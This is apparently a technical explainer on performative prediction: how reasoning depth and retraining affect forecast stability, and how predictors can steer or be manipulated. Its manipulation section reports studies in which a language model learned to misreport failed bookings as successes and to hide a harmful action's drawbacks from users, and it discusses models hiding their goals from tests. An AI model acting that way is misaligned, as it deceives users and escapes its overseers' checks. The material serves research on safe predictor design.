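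Greater depth can also make a failure harder to notice. Suppose the crop price has a slope of −1.5, an equilibrium of 40, and limits of 0 and 100. A forecast of 100 makes farmers plant so much that the price falls to 0, and a forecast of 0 brings a price of 100. A depth-1 predictor that starts near the equilibrium ends up alternating between these two forecasts, which its makers could hardly miss. A depth-2 predictor that starts from 44 announces 49, 60, 86, and then 100 in every later season, even though the price is 0 in each of those seasons. It calculates that a forecast of 100 would lead to a price of 0 and that a forecast of 0 would lead to a price of 100, so it announces 100 again.

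In ordinary retraining, a forecast that has stopped changing is self-consistent. At greater reasoning depths it may not be, so the developers also have to compare it with the outcome.

### Moving part of the way

Many predictors do not adopt each new forecast in full. A developer may train on a mixture of old and new data, or take a few gradient steps from the old model instead of fitting a new one. If φ is the weight on the new forecast, the next announcement is

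p(t+1) = (1 − φ) p(t) + φ Tᵏ(p(t)),

and each round multiplies the distance to the self-consistent forecast by

1 − φ(1 − βᵏ).

The forecasts settle when this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires βᵏ < 1 and φ < 2/(1 − βᵏ). The next table gives the multipliers for a slope of −2.

| Depth | βᵏ | φ = 1 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.2 | Forecasts settle if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.4 | φ is below 2/3 |
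| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | never |
| 3 | −8 | −8 | −3.5 | −0.8 | φ is below 2/9 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 8.5 | 4 | never |

Odd and even depths differ in the direction they move the forecast. Let the equilibrium be 20 and the last forecast 21. One step of reasoning gives 18, which is on the other side of the equilibrium, so a short move from 21 towards 18 brings the forecast closer to 20. Two steps give 24, because applying an opposing reaction twice produces a reinforcing one. The predictor then behaves as if the slope were +4, and even a small move towards 24 takes the forecast further from 20. Three steps give 12, which is in the right direction but much too far, so the predictor has to move a smaller fraction of the way than at depth 1.

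When β is above 1, each new forecast is further from the fixed point than the old one at every depth, and partial updating can't stop this divergence. When β is between −1 and 1, every depth settles at any φ up to 1, though a deeper predictor doesn't always settle faster. With β = −0.9 and φ = 0.5, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the fixed point by 0.05 at depth 1 and by 0.905 at depth 2. A predictor that starts 40 points away comes within one point after 2 rounds at depth 1 and after 37 at depth 2.

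Averaging is also a form of partial updating. A forecaster who announces the average of all past outcomes is a depth-1 forecaster whose φ is 1, then ½, then ⅓, and so on. This weight eventually falls below any positive limit, which is why Bao and Duffy's lone forecasters could settle by averaging even with slopes of −2 and −4. A depth-2 forecaster with the same weights would still drift away from the equilibrium, but more slowly.

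A predictor that solves for the equilibrium avoids the parity problem, even if its estimate of the slope is poor. Suppose that each round it draws a line with estimated slope b through the point given by its latest forecast and outcome, then announces the forecast at which the line's predicted outcome equals the forecast. This is the same as depth 1 with a φ of 1/(1 − b). If the true slope is −2 and b is −3, a predictor that starts from 30, ten above the equilibrium, announces 22.5 and then about 20.6. With this true slope, its forecasts converge to the equilibrium for any estimate below −0.5, whereas a depth-2 predictor diverges even if it knows the slope exactly.

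### The retraining theorem

Real models have many parameters, and their data may change in many ways at once. The basic result for this case is a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about ordinary retraining. It uses the same number ρ as the hardness results, which is sensitivity times smoothness, divided by convexity. The theorem states that retraining brings any two models closer together by a factor of at least ρ:

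distance after retraining ≤ ρ × distance before.

When the model moves by one unit, the data move by at most the sensitivity, which changes the slope of the penalty by at most the sensitivity times the smoothness. A penalty that curves upwards sharply has a well-defined lowest point, and a change in slope moves that point by at most the change divided by the convexity. The retrained model therefore moves by at most ρ, the sensitivity times the smoothness divided by the convexity. If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that exactly one stable model exists and that retraining converges to it from any starting point. A depth-k predictor that simulates the reaction accurately works through k of these retraining steps per deployment, so each deployment reduces its distance from the stable model to at most ρᵏ times what it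 was.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that each condition is necessary for a general guarantee. In one of their examples, the penalty has no curvature. It is the outcome multiplied by the model's single parameter, which can range from −1 to 1. The outcome is a tiny positive multiple of the parameter. If the parameter starts at 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive, and the parameter with the lowest penalty is −1. That makes the outcome slightly negative, so the next retraining selects 1, and the parameter alternates between −1 and 1 forever. Weak influence on the data is therefore not enough for stability if small changes in the data can cause large changes in the trained model.

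A particular loop can be stable even when ρ is above 1. For a single forecast and squared error, slopes of 2 and −2 both give a ρ of 2, but small updates at depth 1 settle only when the slope is −2.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that gradient steps converge under a stricter condition than full retraining, but did not know whether the stricter condition was necessary or came from their method of proof. It seems to have come from the proof, because later work established, according to a summary by Farina and Perdomo, that gradient descent with suitable step sizes also converges whenever ρ is below 1.

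The theorem's condition is stricter than necessary in practice as well. Perdomo and colleagues tested it on credit records for about 18,000 people, with simulated applicants who changed three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants changed their features a little, but did not settle when they changed them a lot. Updating the predictor by gradient steps produced the same pattern, although none of the settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

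With limited data, retraining approaches the stable model and then fluctuates around it. If the observed outcome has a random error of about 1 point each round and the slope is 0.9, a depth-1 predictor's forecasts typically end up 2.3 points from the self-consistent value. At depth 3, the distance is about 1.2 points, because the two extra steps shrink the latest error and make older errors fade faster. This advantage depends on the predictor having the correct slope.

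### When the users look ahead

The people who react to a predictor can also reason to different depths. *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms* (Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) studies users who alter their data to get better treatment from a platform that simply retrains its model. A level-1 job applicant adds the keywords that the current screening model favours. A level-2 applicant expects everyone else to do this, works out what model the platform would train on the resulting applications, and writes for that model instead, which might mean dropping a popular keyword that will soon be worthless.

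If a share αₖ of the users is at level k, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

α₁ρ + α₂ρ² + α₃ρ³ + …

Here ρ is the value for a platform whose users are all at level 1, and as before it must be below 1. The stable model is the same for every mixture of levels, so users who reason more deeply only make the platform reach it sooner. If ρ were 0.8, reducing the distance to the stable model a hundredfold would take at most 19 rounds with 90% of users at level 1 and the rest at level 2, and at most 11 with the shares reversed.

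Zhu and colleagues used an adapted version of the credit simulator to simulate these two mixtures and an even split. Convergence was indeed faster with more level-2 users, but the users gained nothing in the long run, because every level makes the same choice once the model is stable. Users can do better only by coordinating.

The proof also connects users' depth with the predictor's. Let G(θ) be the model that the platform would train after deploying θ to level-1 users. Level-2 users behave as level-1 users would if G(θ) were already in use, so the platform gets G(G(θ)) when it trains on their data. With level-k users, a single deployment gives the platform the same model as k retraining steps with level-1 users. A depth-k predictor facing level-1 users would compute those k steps itself and deploy the same model.

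An observer who saw only the series of models could not tell whether the predictor or its users had looked ahead. If a lender's score went from 20% to 11.6%, the lender might have worked out two steps, or the borrowers might have expected the score to fall to 14% and acted on that. To measure depth in a real feedback loop, a researcher would have to measure the users' reactions separately.

Look-ahead by users can also make a loop impossible to stabilize by partial updating. If the slope is −2 for level-1 users, it is +4 for a population of level-2 users. The feedback is then reinforcing, and no depth or weight φ will make the predictor's forecasts settle.

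The formula in Zhu and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit that ignores the sign of the feedback, so mixtures can be much more stable than the limit implies. With a slope of −0.9 and users divided equally between levels 1 and 2, the limit is 0.855. In the straight-line case, the true multiplier is half of −0.9 plus half of 0.81, or −0.045, because the two groups push the data in opposite directions and almost cancel out.

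### Mixed depths in one market

Evans and colleagues give exact conditions for this kind of cancellation in their model of people forecasting a price. The anchor, which people at level 0 use as their forecast, is a running average of past prices. Each round it moves a fraction φ of the way towards the latest price.

If ωₖ is the share of people at level k, the average forecast is ω₀ + ω₁β + ω₂β² + … times as far from equilibrium as the anchor. The price reacts to that average with slope β, so its distance from equilibrium is ψ times the anchor's, where

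ψ = β(ω₀ + ω₁β + ω₂β² + …).

Since the anchor moves a fraction φ of the way to this price, each round multiplies the anchor's distance by 1 − φ + φψ. The market settles if this number is between −1 and 1, or equivalently if

1 − 2/φ < ψ < 1.

Evans and colleagues count levels from an average of past outcomes, and the market's reaction adds one more step. So a market where everyone is at level k behaves like a single predictor at depth k + 1 with the same φ. The next table shows some mixtures for a slope of −2.

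| People in the market | ψ | The market settles if |
|---|---|---|
| All at level 0 | −2 | φ is below 2/3 |
| All at level 1 | 4 | never |
| 60% at level 0, 40% at level 1 | 0.4 | φ is anything up to 1 |
| Half at level 0, half at level 1 | 1 | never (the distance stays the same) |
| A quarter at each of levels 0 to 3 | 2.5 | never |

The 60/40 mixture works because the forecast errors of the two levels mostly cancel. Suppose the equilibrium price is 20 and the anchor is 26. Level-0 people forecast 26 and level-1 people forecast 8. If everyone were at level 0, the price would be 8, and if everyone were at level 1, it would be 44. The mixture's average forecast is 18.8, which leads to a price of 22.4. But if slightly more than a tenth of the people moved from level 0 to level 1, the market would become unstable at every φ.

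A single predictor can produce the same cancellation by updating partially at depth 1, which means taking a weighted average of its old (depth-0) forecast and the depth-1 forecast. With a slope of −2, a weight of one-third on the depth-1 forecast gives exactly the equilibrium.

When β is between −1 and 1, the market settles whatever the mixture, even if it changes every round. *Online Appendix A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2024) gives the proof. Each power of β is at most 1 in size, so ψ is no larger than β in size, and the anchor gets closer to equilibrium every round. The appendix states a tighter limit of β², which fails when some people are at level 0, but the looser limit is enough for the proof. When β is above 1, ψ is also above 1 for every mixture, and the market never settles.

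Slopes below −1 are the hard case, because the outcome depends on the mixture of levels and people may change their level as they learn. Evans and colleagues simulated a market with a slope of −2 that started with a quarter of the people at each of levels 0 to 3. When the anchor stayed fixed and people gradually switched to whichever level had just forecast best, the best level alternated between 0 and 1, and the price seemed to fall into an 11-round cycle that was not centred on the equilibrium. When the anchor also followed past prices, the market settled quickly.

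If the share of people at each level had stayed fixed, the starting mixture would have been unstable at every φ. People's movement between levels must therefore have helped to stabilise the market, although it was not enough without a moving anchor. A lone predictor has no such mixture of people to shift, so if it is stuck at depth 2 with a slope of −2, only a change in its own method can help.

### Strong feedback

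The hardness results showed that finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable when ρ is well above 1. Two papers from 2026 are about what developers could still achieve in that case.

In September, Farina and Perdomo described the method already mentioned, which uses elimination to find a stable random mixture with few deployments. With a single forecast, it amounts to bisection, as in the earlier crop-price example, but with real announcements instead of simulated ones. Suppose a crop price has a slope of −2, an equilibrium of 20 and a floor of zero, and the forecaster knows only that the equilibrium is between 0 and 100. A forecast of 50 leads to a price of 0, so the forecaster rules out everything above 50 and announces 25 next.

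This search uses only the direction of each error, so a steep slope makes the errors larger but does not mislead the forecaster. Calculating further steps cannot send the search the wrong way either.

When the models have many parameters, the algorithm deploys one, collects data, and estimates which direction to move the parameters to reduce the penalty on those data. It then discards the part of the parameter space in the opposite direction and picks its next model from what remains. When little remains, it stops deploying models and calculates how often to use each one it has tried so that the mixture is stable.

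This last calculation matters in cases like the side road described earlier, which was either full or empty. The search would approach 30 minutes from both sides without finding a forecast that comes true. The weights would then balance forecasts that are too low against those that are too high.

Bisection also helps when feedback is just weak enough for retraining to work. With a slope of 0.99, depth-1 retraining takes 368 rounds to get from 40 points away to within one point of the self-consistent forecast. If the outcomes are exact, bisection takes seven announcements to narrow a 100-point range to less than one point. Noise would make this harder, since a forecast one point too high would miss the outcome by only a hundredth of a point. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee applies to the excess penalty, which would be tiny here, and not to the distance from the self-consistent forecast.

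Farina and Perdomo prove that no algorithm can reach high precision with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. The method's drawback is that early announcements may be far off. In the crop example, farmers who trusted the first forecast would have sold at a price of zero.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) studies what retraining converges to when a model strongly influences what it predicts. Hardt assumes that the outcome is a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the forecast. For a video platform that predicts watch time, the signal might be a video's quality, and the forecast affects watch time because the platform gives more prominence to videos with high forecasts.

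Hardt's first remedy is to add a penalty of strength δ for large forecasts. This divides each retrained forecast by 1 + δ, so the multiplier becomes β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore settles at any slope if δ is large enough. A depth-k predictor that applied the penalty only to its final answer would need a larger δ, since its multiplier would be βᵏ/(1 + δ). With a slope of 1.5, δ has to exceed 0.5 at depth 1 and about 2.4 at depth 3.

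The penalty also changes where the forecasts settle. Suppose two videos would get 2 minutes and 1 minute of watch time from their quality alone, β is 1.5 and δ is 1. The forecasts settle at 4 and 2 minutes. This ranks the videos correctly, but the video forecast to get 4 minutes actually gets 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 8. No sensible forecast would come true, because the self-consistent values in this linear model are −4 and −2 minutes, which are impossible and put the videos in the wrong order. Under strong reinforcing feedback, retraining with a penalty can recover a ranking but not an accurate forecast.

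Even the ranking is reliable only if the model influences every item equally. Hardt allows the influence to vary and shows that each forecast then settles at the signal divided by 1 + δ − β, with that item's own β. With the same δ, the forecast for a video with a signal of 2 minutes and a β of 0.5 would settle at 1.3 minutes, while the forecast for a worse video, with a signal of 1.5 minutes and a β of 1.5, would settle at 3 minutes. A platform that promotes some kinds of video more aggressively than others could not rely on retraining to find the best ones.

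For opposing feedback, the penalty has no obvious advantage over partial updating. With a slope of −2, an equilibrium of 20 and a δ of 2, the penalised forecast settles at 12 and the outcome is 36, whereas partial updating at depth 1 reaches the equilibrium. Hardt shows how to convert the penalised forecast back into the self-consistent one if β is known. Hardt also shows how to estimate β from two consecutive retrainings, even if the forecasts are diverging. The estimate is reliable only if the signal and the feedback stay the same between rounds.

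Hardt's second remedy suits platforms that need only a ranking. After each retraining, the platform rescales all the forecasts so that their overall size stays constant. If the feedback is positive and equally strong for every item, the relative sizes of the forecasts converge to those of the signal, whatever the feedback's strength. But convergence can be slow. If the model's influence accounts for 90% of the outcome and quality for 10%, Hardt's upper bound on the remaining discrepancy shrinks by 10% a round and takes 44 rounds to fall to a hundredth of its starting value.

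The same analysis applies to language models that train on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each new training set comes from the previous model and the rest is real text, the generated share is the feedback slope. With 10% real text, each round removes 10% of the remaining difference between the model and the real text, so half of it is gone after seven rounds. The difference shrinks much more slowly if developers keep all their old data and add to it each round. If 10% of every addition is real, halving the difference eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the errors that build up when each model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's text.

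## Manipulation by the predictor and of the predictor

Anyone who controls a forecast that changes events has some control over those events. A predictor may push outcomes towards those that are easy to predict, and outsiders who know how it reasons may push its forecasts towards outcomes that suit them. Most of the evidence on both dangers comes from mathematics and simulations. One experiment studied people who saw an AI's predictions, and another trained a language model on simulated users. None of the evidence comes from predictors in real feedback loops.

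### Why steering needs a reward for consequences

A predictor can influence events without steering them, and the influence may be welcome. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a system that warns drivers of a collision. If the driver brakes and avoids the collision, the warning has served its purpose even though its prediction turns out to be false.

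They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would improve the learner's score, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience. In the lending example, there is an incentive to announce a score of zero because that score has the lowest expected penalty. Retraining hides this incentive because it treats the outcome as fixed, while training on the realised score reveals it. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive if the effects of its forecasts are too hard to learn.

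Rubi and Johannes point out that a predictor that optimized its total score over all its answers would also gain by influencing which questions people ask. It would try to attract a rapid stream of easy questions if it were maximizing total accuracy, or to stop people asking questions if it were minimizing total error. They think training probably produces predictors that treat each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this.

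### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

When any of several forecasts would come true if announced, a predictor that chooses among them also chooses what happens. In an example from Rubi and Johannes, an event has an 80% chance if the predictor announces 80%, and a 30% chance if it announces 30%. Both forecasts are honest, but their expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21. A predictor that minimises its expected squared error will therefore choose 80% over 30%, which makes the event far more likely. Developers who checked only whether the forecast came true would find nothing wrong.

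In other cases, the score doesn't determine which forecast the predictor chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so a predictor choosing between these two on accuracy would be indifferent. Some incidental feature of the predictor would then determine whether a run was likely.

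Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a capable predictor might use this freedom to bring about highly predictable worlds. They consider this dangerous because such worlds are generally not good, and note that living people are harder to predict than dead ones. Their argument concerns possible future systems and assumes that the predictor searches for forecasts that score well.

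People's reactions offer some protection, since people will usually refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast says it will end badly. But a forecast can look good to people who don't understand the future it describes. People may also have good reason to fulfil a forecast they dislike. If a trusted predictor announces that share prices will fall, each shareholder is better off selling, and the price falls. Rubi and Johannes are less worried about forecasts that merely look good, because once a forecast looks good enough for people to act on it, the predictor may gain nothing by making it look better.

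A predictor that only takes steps from an anchor doesn't compare self-consistent forecasts or choose among them, but it can still reach a harmful one. In the bank example, an anchor of 65% is above the tipping point of 60%, so the forecasts rise to 66%, 67% and 69% at depths 1, 2 and 3, and eventually to 90%, even though the predictor isn't selecting for a run. Hubinger and colleagues say that cutting the recursion off at a certain depth isn't necessarily dangerous, but they find it worrying that nobody knows what anchor a model would use or what forecasts would result.

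Developers who know the anchor and the reaction function can work out what an iterating predictor will forecast, and may be able to prevent a harmful forecast by choosing a different anchor. But a predictor that searches for high scores may find the harmful forecast from any anchor.

### Self-fulfilment without any incentive

People can make a forecast come true even if the predictor learns nothing from them. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 participants completed five rounds of a task based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which the result of a choice depends on an earlier prediction of it. After each round, participants learned what the AI had predicted and what they had gained. The AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its rule for making predictions never changed. Participants' average estimate of its accuracy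 stayed at about 57.6%, so growing trust doesn't seem to explain the rise.

Accuracy rose because the participants moved towards the predictor's forecasts, but an engineer who saw only the accuracy figures might have concluded that the predictor was improving or had learned to steer. A rise in accuracy after deployment is therefore poor evidence of steering unless the engineer also knows that the forecasts changed.

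Harm doesn't require an incentive either. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that rated pneumonia as less risky for patients with asthma, who had done well because hospitals already treated them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the forecast to treat them less aggressively, some of them would have been in danger. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites research showing that simple retraining can make a model worse when its predictions affect outcomes, and that even an accurate model can have unwanted effects in healthcare.

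### Tests of learning algorithms

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues designed two small "unit tests" to check whether a training method reveals the incentive to influence future data. The tests use very simple learners, but they show that a method can reward such influence even if its designers meant to reward only the current prediction.

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first has no random variation in the next round. Predicting zero for both minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to that error, but reduces total error over time if the first number's variance is normally more than 0.25.

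The other test is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but always cooperating averages 0 and always defecting averages −0.5. The learning algorithm is set to maximize only the current reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

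Ordinary gradient descent passed the prediction test, and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, passed the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many learners failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. A learner that had done worse in earlier rounds to make later ones easier could score well when the learners were compared, and so be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent comparisons.

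Cooperation also occurred without a longer time horizon. Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although it valued only the current reward and had no outer selection process. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of the time it either cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, or defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Because of this correlation, it overestimated the value of cooperating relative to defecting.

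The Q-learning result suggests a risk for predictors that learn from their own past. If a predictor's new forecasts resemble its earlier ones, it may attribute good results to a new forecast when an earlier one produced them. It could then act as if it were steering outcomes, even without planning ahead or representing its own influence.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service that predicts which articles people will click on. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Because of these built-in effects, every version of the recommender changed its audience. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. At the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60% and less when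 it was below, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence.

Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit from their own influence, greatly reduced failures in the unit tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Later tests

Recommenders that learn to maximise long-run results have a direct incentive to change what their users want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, focus on the incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. To predict changes in preferences before a new recommender is deployed, they trained a model on records of past interactions to estimate how users would respond to it. This method was effective in simulations.

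Language models can learn to influence the people who score them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. Each round used reactions to the latest version of the model, as would happen if a developer repeatedly deployed the model and retrained it on user feedback.

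In one setting, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience, which could make them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. This setting is the closest to a steering forecast, because the model's advice changed an event that improved its score. In another setting, users could not see the error when a booking failed, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

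Manipulation emerged within a few rounds of training. It also emerged when only 2% of users rewarded it. The model used background information to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before training. A developer who measured average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

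These results show that a language model can learn to steer people when its reward depends on their reactions. They are weaker evidence about forecasters, because the model was rewarded for approval instead of accuracy. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users who enjoyed harmful actions were unrealistic, though they think a small minority of real users could give similar feedback.

Hubinger and colleagues propose a test that needs no training. A researcher tells a language model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The researcher then asks again, but says that people will ignore the model's answer. If the model uses its influence to make its forecasts easier, it should favour simple experiments only in the first version. Hubinger and colleagues do not report results for this test.

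A difference between the two answers would not prove steering. If people will follow the answer, the model can name almost any experiment and be right about what they will run. If they will ignore it, the model has to work out what they would have done anyway. An honest model could therefore give different answers, and it might name a simple experiment because simple experiments are good advice. A language model might also be imitating a person who would steer. For their tests of goal-directed behaviour in general, Hubinger and colleagues suggest comparing the model's answers with people's, but they add that a model trying to hide its goals could pass.

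The test would be more informative if the researcher knew the reaction function. Suppose forecasts of 30% and 80% are both self-consistent, with a tipping point at 50%, and the researcher changes the last published forecast from 35% to 75%. A model that reasons in steps should move towards 30% when it sees 35%, and towards 80% when it sees 75%. A model that maximises its score should give the same high answer both times.

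The tests by Krueger and colleagues evaluate learning algorithms, so they can't be applied in the same way to a language model that has already been trained. A researcher could train the model further in the Prisoner's Dilemma and see whether it learns to cooperate with its future self. Describing the game in a prompt would be less informative, since the model might just imitate a player who thinks ahead.

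### What an outsider can move

An outsider who wants to influence a forecast can try to change the predictor's anchor or its beliefs about how people react. Which works better depends on depth. Applying the straight-line reaction T(p) = γ + βp to an anchor a gives γ + βa after one step and γ + βγ + β²a after two. After k steps it gives

Tᵏ(a) = βᵏa + γ(1 + β + β² + … + βᵏ⁻¹).

The sum in brackets equals (1 − βᵏ)/(1 − β). Raising the anchor by one unit therefore moves the forecast by βᵏ, and raising the predictor's estimate of γ by one unit moves it by (1 − βᵏ)/(1 − β). The table shows both effects for two slopes.

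| Depth | β = 0.9: anchor up by 1 | β = 0.9: believed γ up by 1 | β = −0.9: anchor up by 1 | β = −0.9: believed γ up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 4.1 | −0.59 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 8.8 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.53 |

With a slope β of 0.9, greater reasoning depth k makes the predictor less vulnerable to a planted anchor but more vulnerable to false beliefs about how people react. The forecast is a weighted average of the anchor, with weight βᵏ, and the value the predictor believes is self-consistent, with weight 1 − βᵏ, so each step shifts weight from the anchor to the believed value. A small error in γ has a large effect because it shifts the believed value by ten times the error.

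With a slope of −0.9, the forecast moves by at most the error in γ at any depth. To push the forecast in a chosen direction, an outsider would also need to know whether the depth was odd or even, since raising the anchor lowers the forecast at odd depths and raises it at even ones. When the slope is above 1 or below −1, depth no longer protects against a planted anchor. With the crop-price slope of −1.5, raising the anchor by one unit lowers the depth-3 forecast by about 3.4.

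The past self's last forecast is hard to fake if it is on public record. A predictor facing a new question might instead start from a market price, which a rich trader can move. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates an election betting market and finds that large traders can shift the price in proportion to their share of the market's capital. How long the distortion lasts depends on how quickly the other traders learn and how much they follow the crowd. If traders pushed the price up by 10 points and β were 0.9, a predictor that started from that price would raise its forecast by 9 points at depth 1 but about 1 point at depth 20.

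The predictor could acquire false beliefs about the reaction from people who stage their responses while its makers are gathering data, or from misleading accounts of how people behave. Strong feedback makes this deception hard to notice. Suppose β is 0.9, the predictor solves for the equilibrium, and its value of γ is one unit too high. It announces a forecast 10 units too high, which raises the outcome by 9 units, so the makers see an error of only one unit.

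Shallow reasoning may only delay this effect. If a depth-1 predictor uses the same false γ and starts each round from its previous forecast, its forecasts will be 1 unit too high in the first round, 1.9 in the second and 4.1 in the fifth, with the error approaching 10. The delay gives its makers time to compare forecasts with outcomes. Ordinary retraining avoids the problem because it doesn't need a value of γ, though an outsider could still falsify the recorded outcomes.

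An outsider can also profit without changing the forecast. Suppose the reaction function has a slope of 0.5 and a self-consistent price of 40, and the last forecast was 80. A depth-2 predictor then announces 50, and the price turns out to be 45. A trader who knew the depth and the reaction function could foresee both numbers and sell to people who trusted the forecast of 50. If the predictor announced 40 instead, the price would also be 40, and the trader could not profit this way.

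### Pushing a forecast over a tipping point

Depth gives much less protection when there are several self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, an outsider who moves the anchor from 58% to 62% pushes it over the tipping point at 60%. As in the startup example, the forecasts then diverge as depth increases:

| Depth | Anchor of 58% | Anchor of 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56% | 64% |
| 10 | 43% | 73% |
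| 20 | 10% | 89% |

By depth 20, the four-point push has made a run probable, where calm was probable before. A depth-1 predictor would reach the same forecasts after 20 rounds of retraining, but its makers could intervene between rounds.

False beliefs can move the tipping point in a predictor's calculations. If the predictor believed that every forecast made a run two percentage points more likely than it does, the calculated tipping point would be about 52%. With an anchor of 55%, a deep predictor would then announce about 95%. The actual chance of a run would be about 93%, so the forecast would seem accurate, even though the same predictor with correct beliefs would have announced 10%.

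### When users coordinate

The people whose data train a predictor can also manipulate it, but not by thinking further ahead than one another. In the model by Zhu and colleagues, a user who does this alone gains nothing in the long run, because one person's data barely affect the predictor that retraining eventually produces.

A coordinated group can choose its data to influence the model. In Zhu and colleagues' main example, a platform tries to predict people's labels accurately, while the people want its predictions to match some target. The people can change their labels but not their other features. Suppose a delivery company predicts journey times from couriers' reports. A route takes 30 minutes, but the couriers want the company to allow 40. One courier who reports 40 minutes hardly changes the prediction, so individuals have no reason to lie. But if all of them report 40, the retrained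 model predicts 40.

Zhu and colleagues measure users' utility in this example by the squared gap between the prediction and their target. Coordination reduces the gap from 10 minutes to zero, a gain of 10² = 100. In general, the gain is the average squared difference between the accurate prediction and the target, so it can be arbitrarily large. The calculation leaves out any drawbacks of lying or of holding the group together.

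Users gain nothing by coordinating if their utility is a fixed multiple of the platform's loss. If the multiple is negative, both sides want the same thing, and each user's selfish choice already serves the group. If it is positive, users gain in proportion to what the platform loses, but what they give up to steer the model cancels the benefit. The couriers can gain because their goal overlaps only partly with the company's. Both care about the prediction, but the company wants it to match the reports, while the couriers want it to match their target.

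Zhu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain when the population's data respond linearly to its strategy. The limit is proportional to the square of an "alignment term", which combines the direction users want the model to move with the direction their coordinated data would push it. The gain is zero if these directions are at right angles, after adjusting for how easily the model moves in each. It can be large if the directions overlap and the platform's loss is nearly flat in that direction, because small changes in the data then move the model a long way.

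A larger group isn't always more successful. If only half the couriers take part, they have to report 50 minutes to bring the average up to the target of 40. If the rest then join and also report 50, the prediction rises to 50, which is as far from the target as the original 30. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with credit records, where a strategy designed for one group size pushed the model too far when more people adopted it. When the users' gain was exactly the platform's loss, the smallest groups did best, because the model hardly responded to them.

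Deeper reasoning would not have helped the delivery company. If all the couriers report 40 minutes whatever the company predicts, the reaction function is flat, and reasoning at any depth of 1 or more gives a forecast of 40. The forecast also matches the recorded times exactly, so the company would have to time the journeys itself to discover the deception.

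## Designs that fix the depth or remove the choice

A predictor that can't choose among forecasts can't use that choice to steer events. Several designs therefore fix the number of reasoning steps the predictor takes, or let a rule or a person choose among self-consistent forecasts. The evidence for these designs comes from mathematical arguments and small simulations with artificial outcomes, not from studies of people, language models playing games, or predictors in real feedback loops.

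### Hidden forecasts

The oldest of these designs trains an oracle only on forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call it a counterfactual oracle. Whenever someone asks a question, the system hides the answer with a small probability. An automatic process then records the hidden answer, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases the oracle gets zero reward, and the system switches it off before anyone reads the answer. The reward is

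R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if not, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer o with the outcome F. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers, so it does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads it.

In the startup example, this oracle answers 40%, the founder's chance of success when she gets no answer. This answer is at depth 0 and uses the no-answer outcome as the anchor. The oracle gains nothing by steering or by choosing among self-consistent forecasts, but its forecast is usually false once people read it. If the founder reads 40%, her chance falls to 31%.

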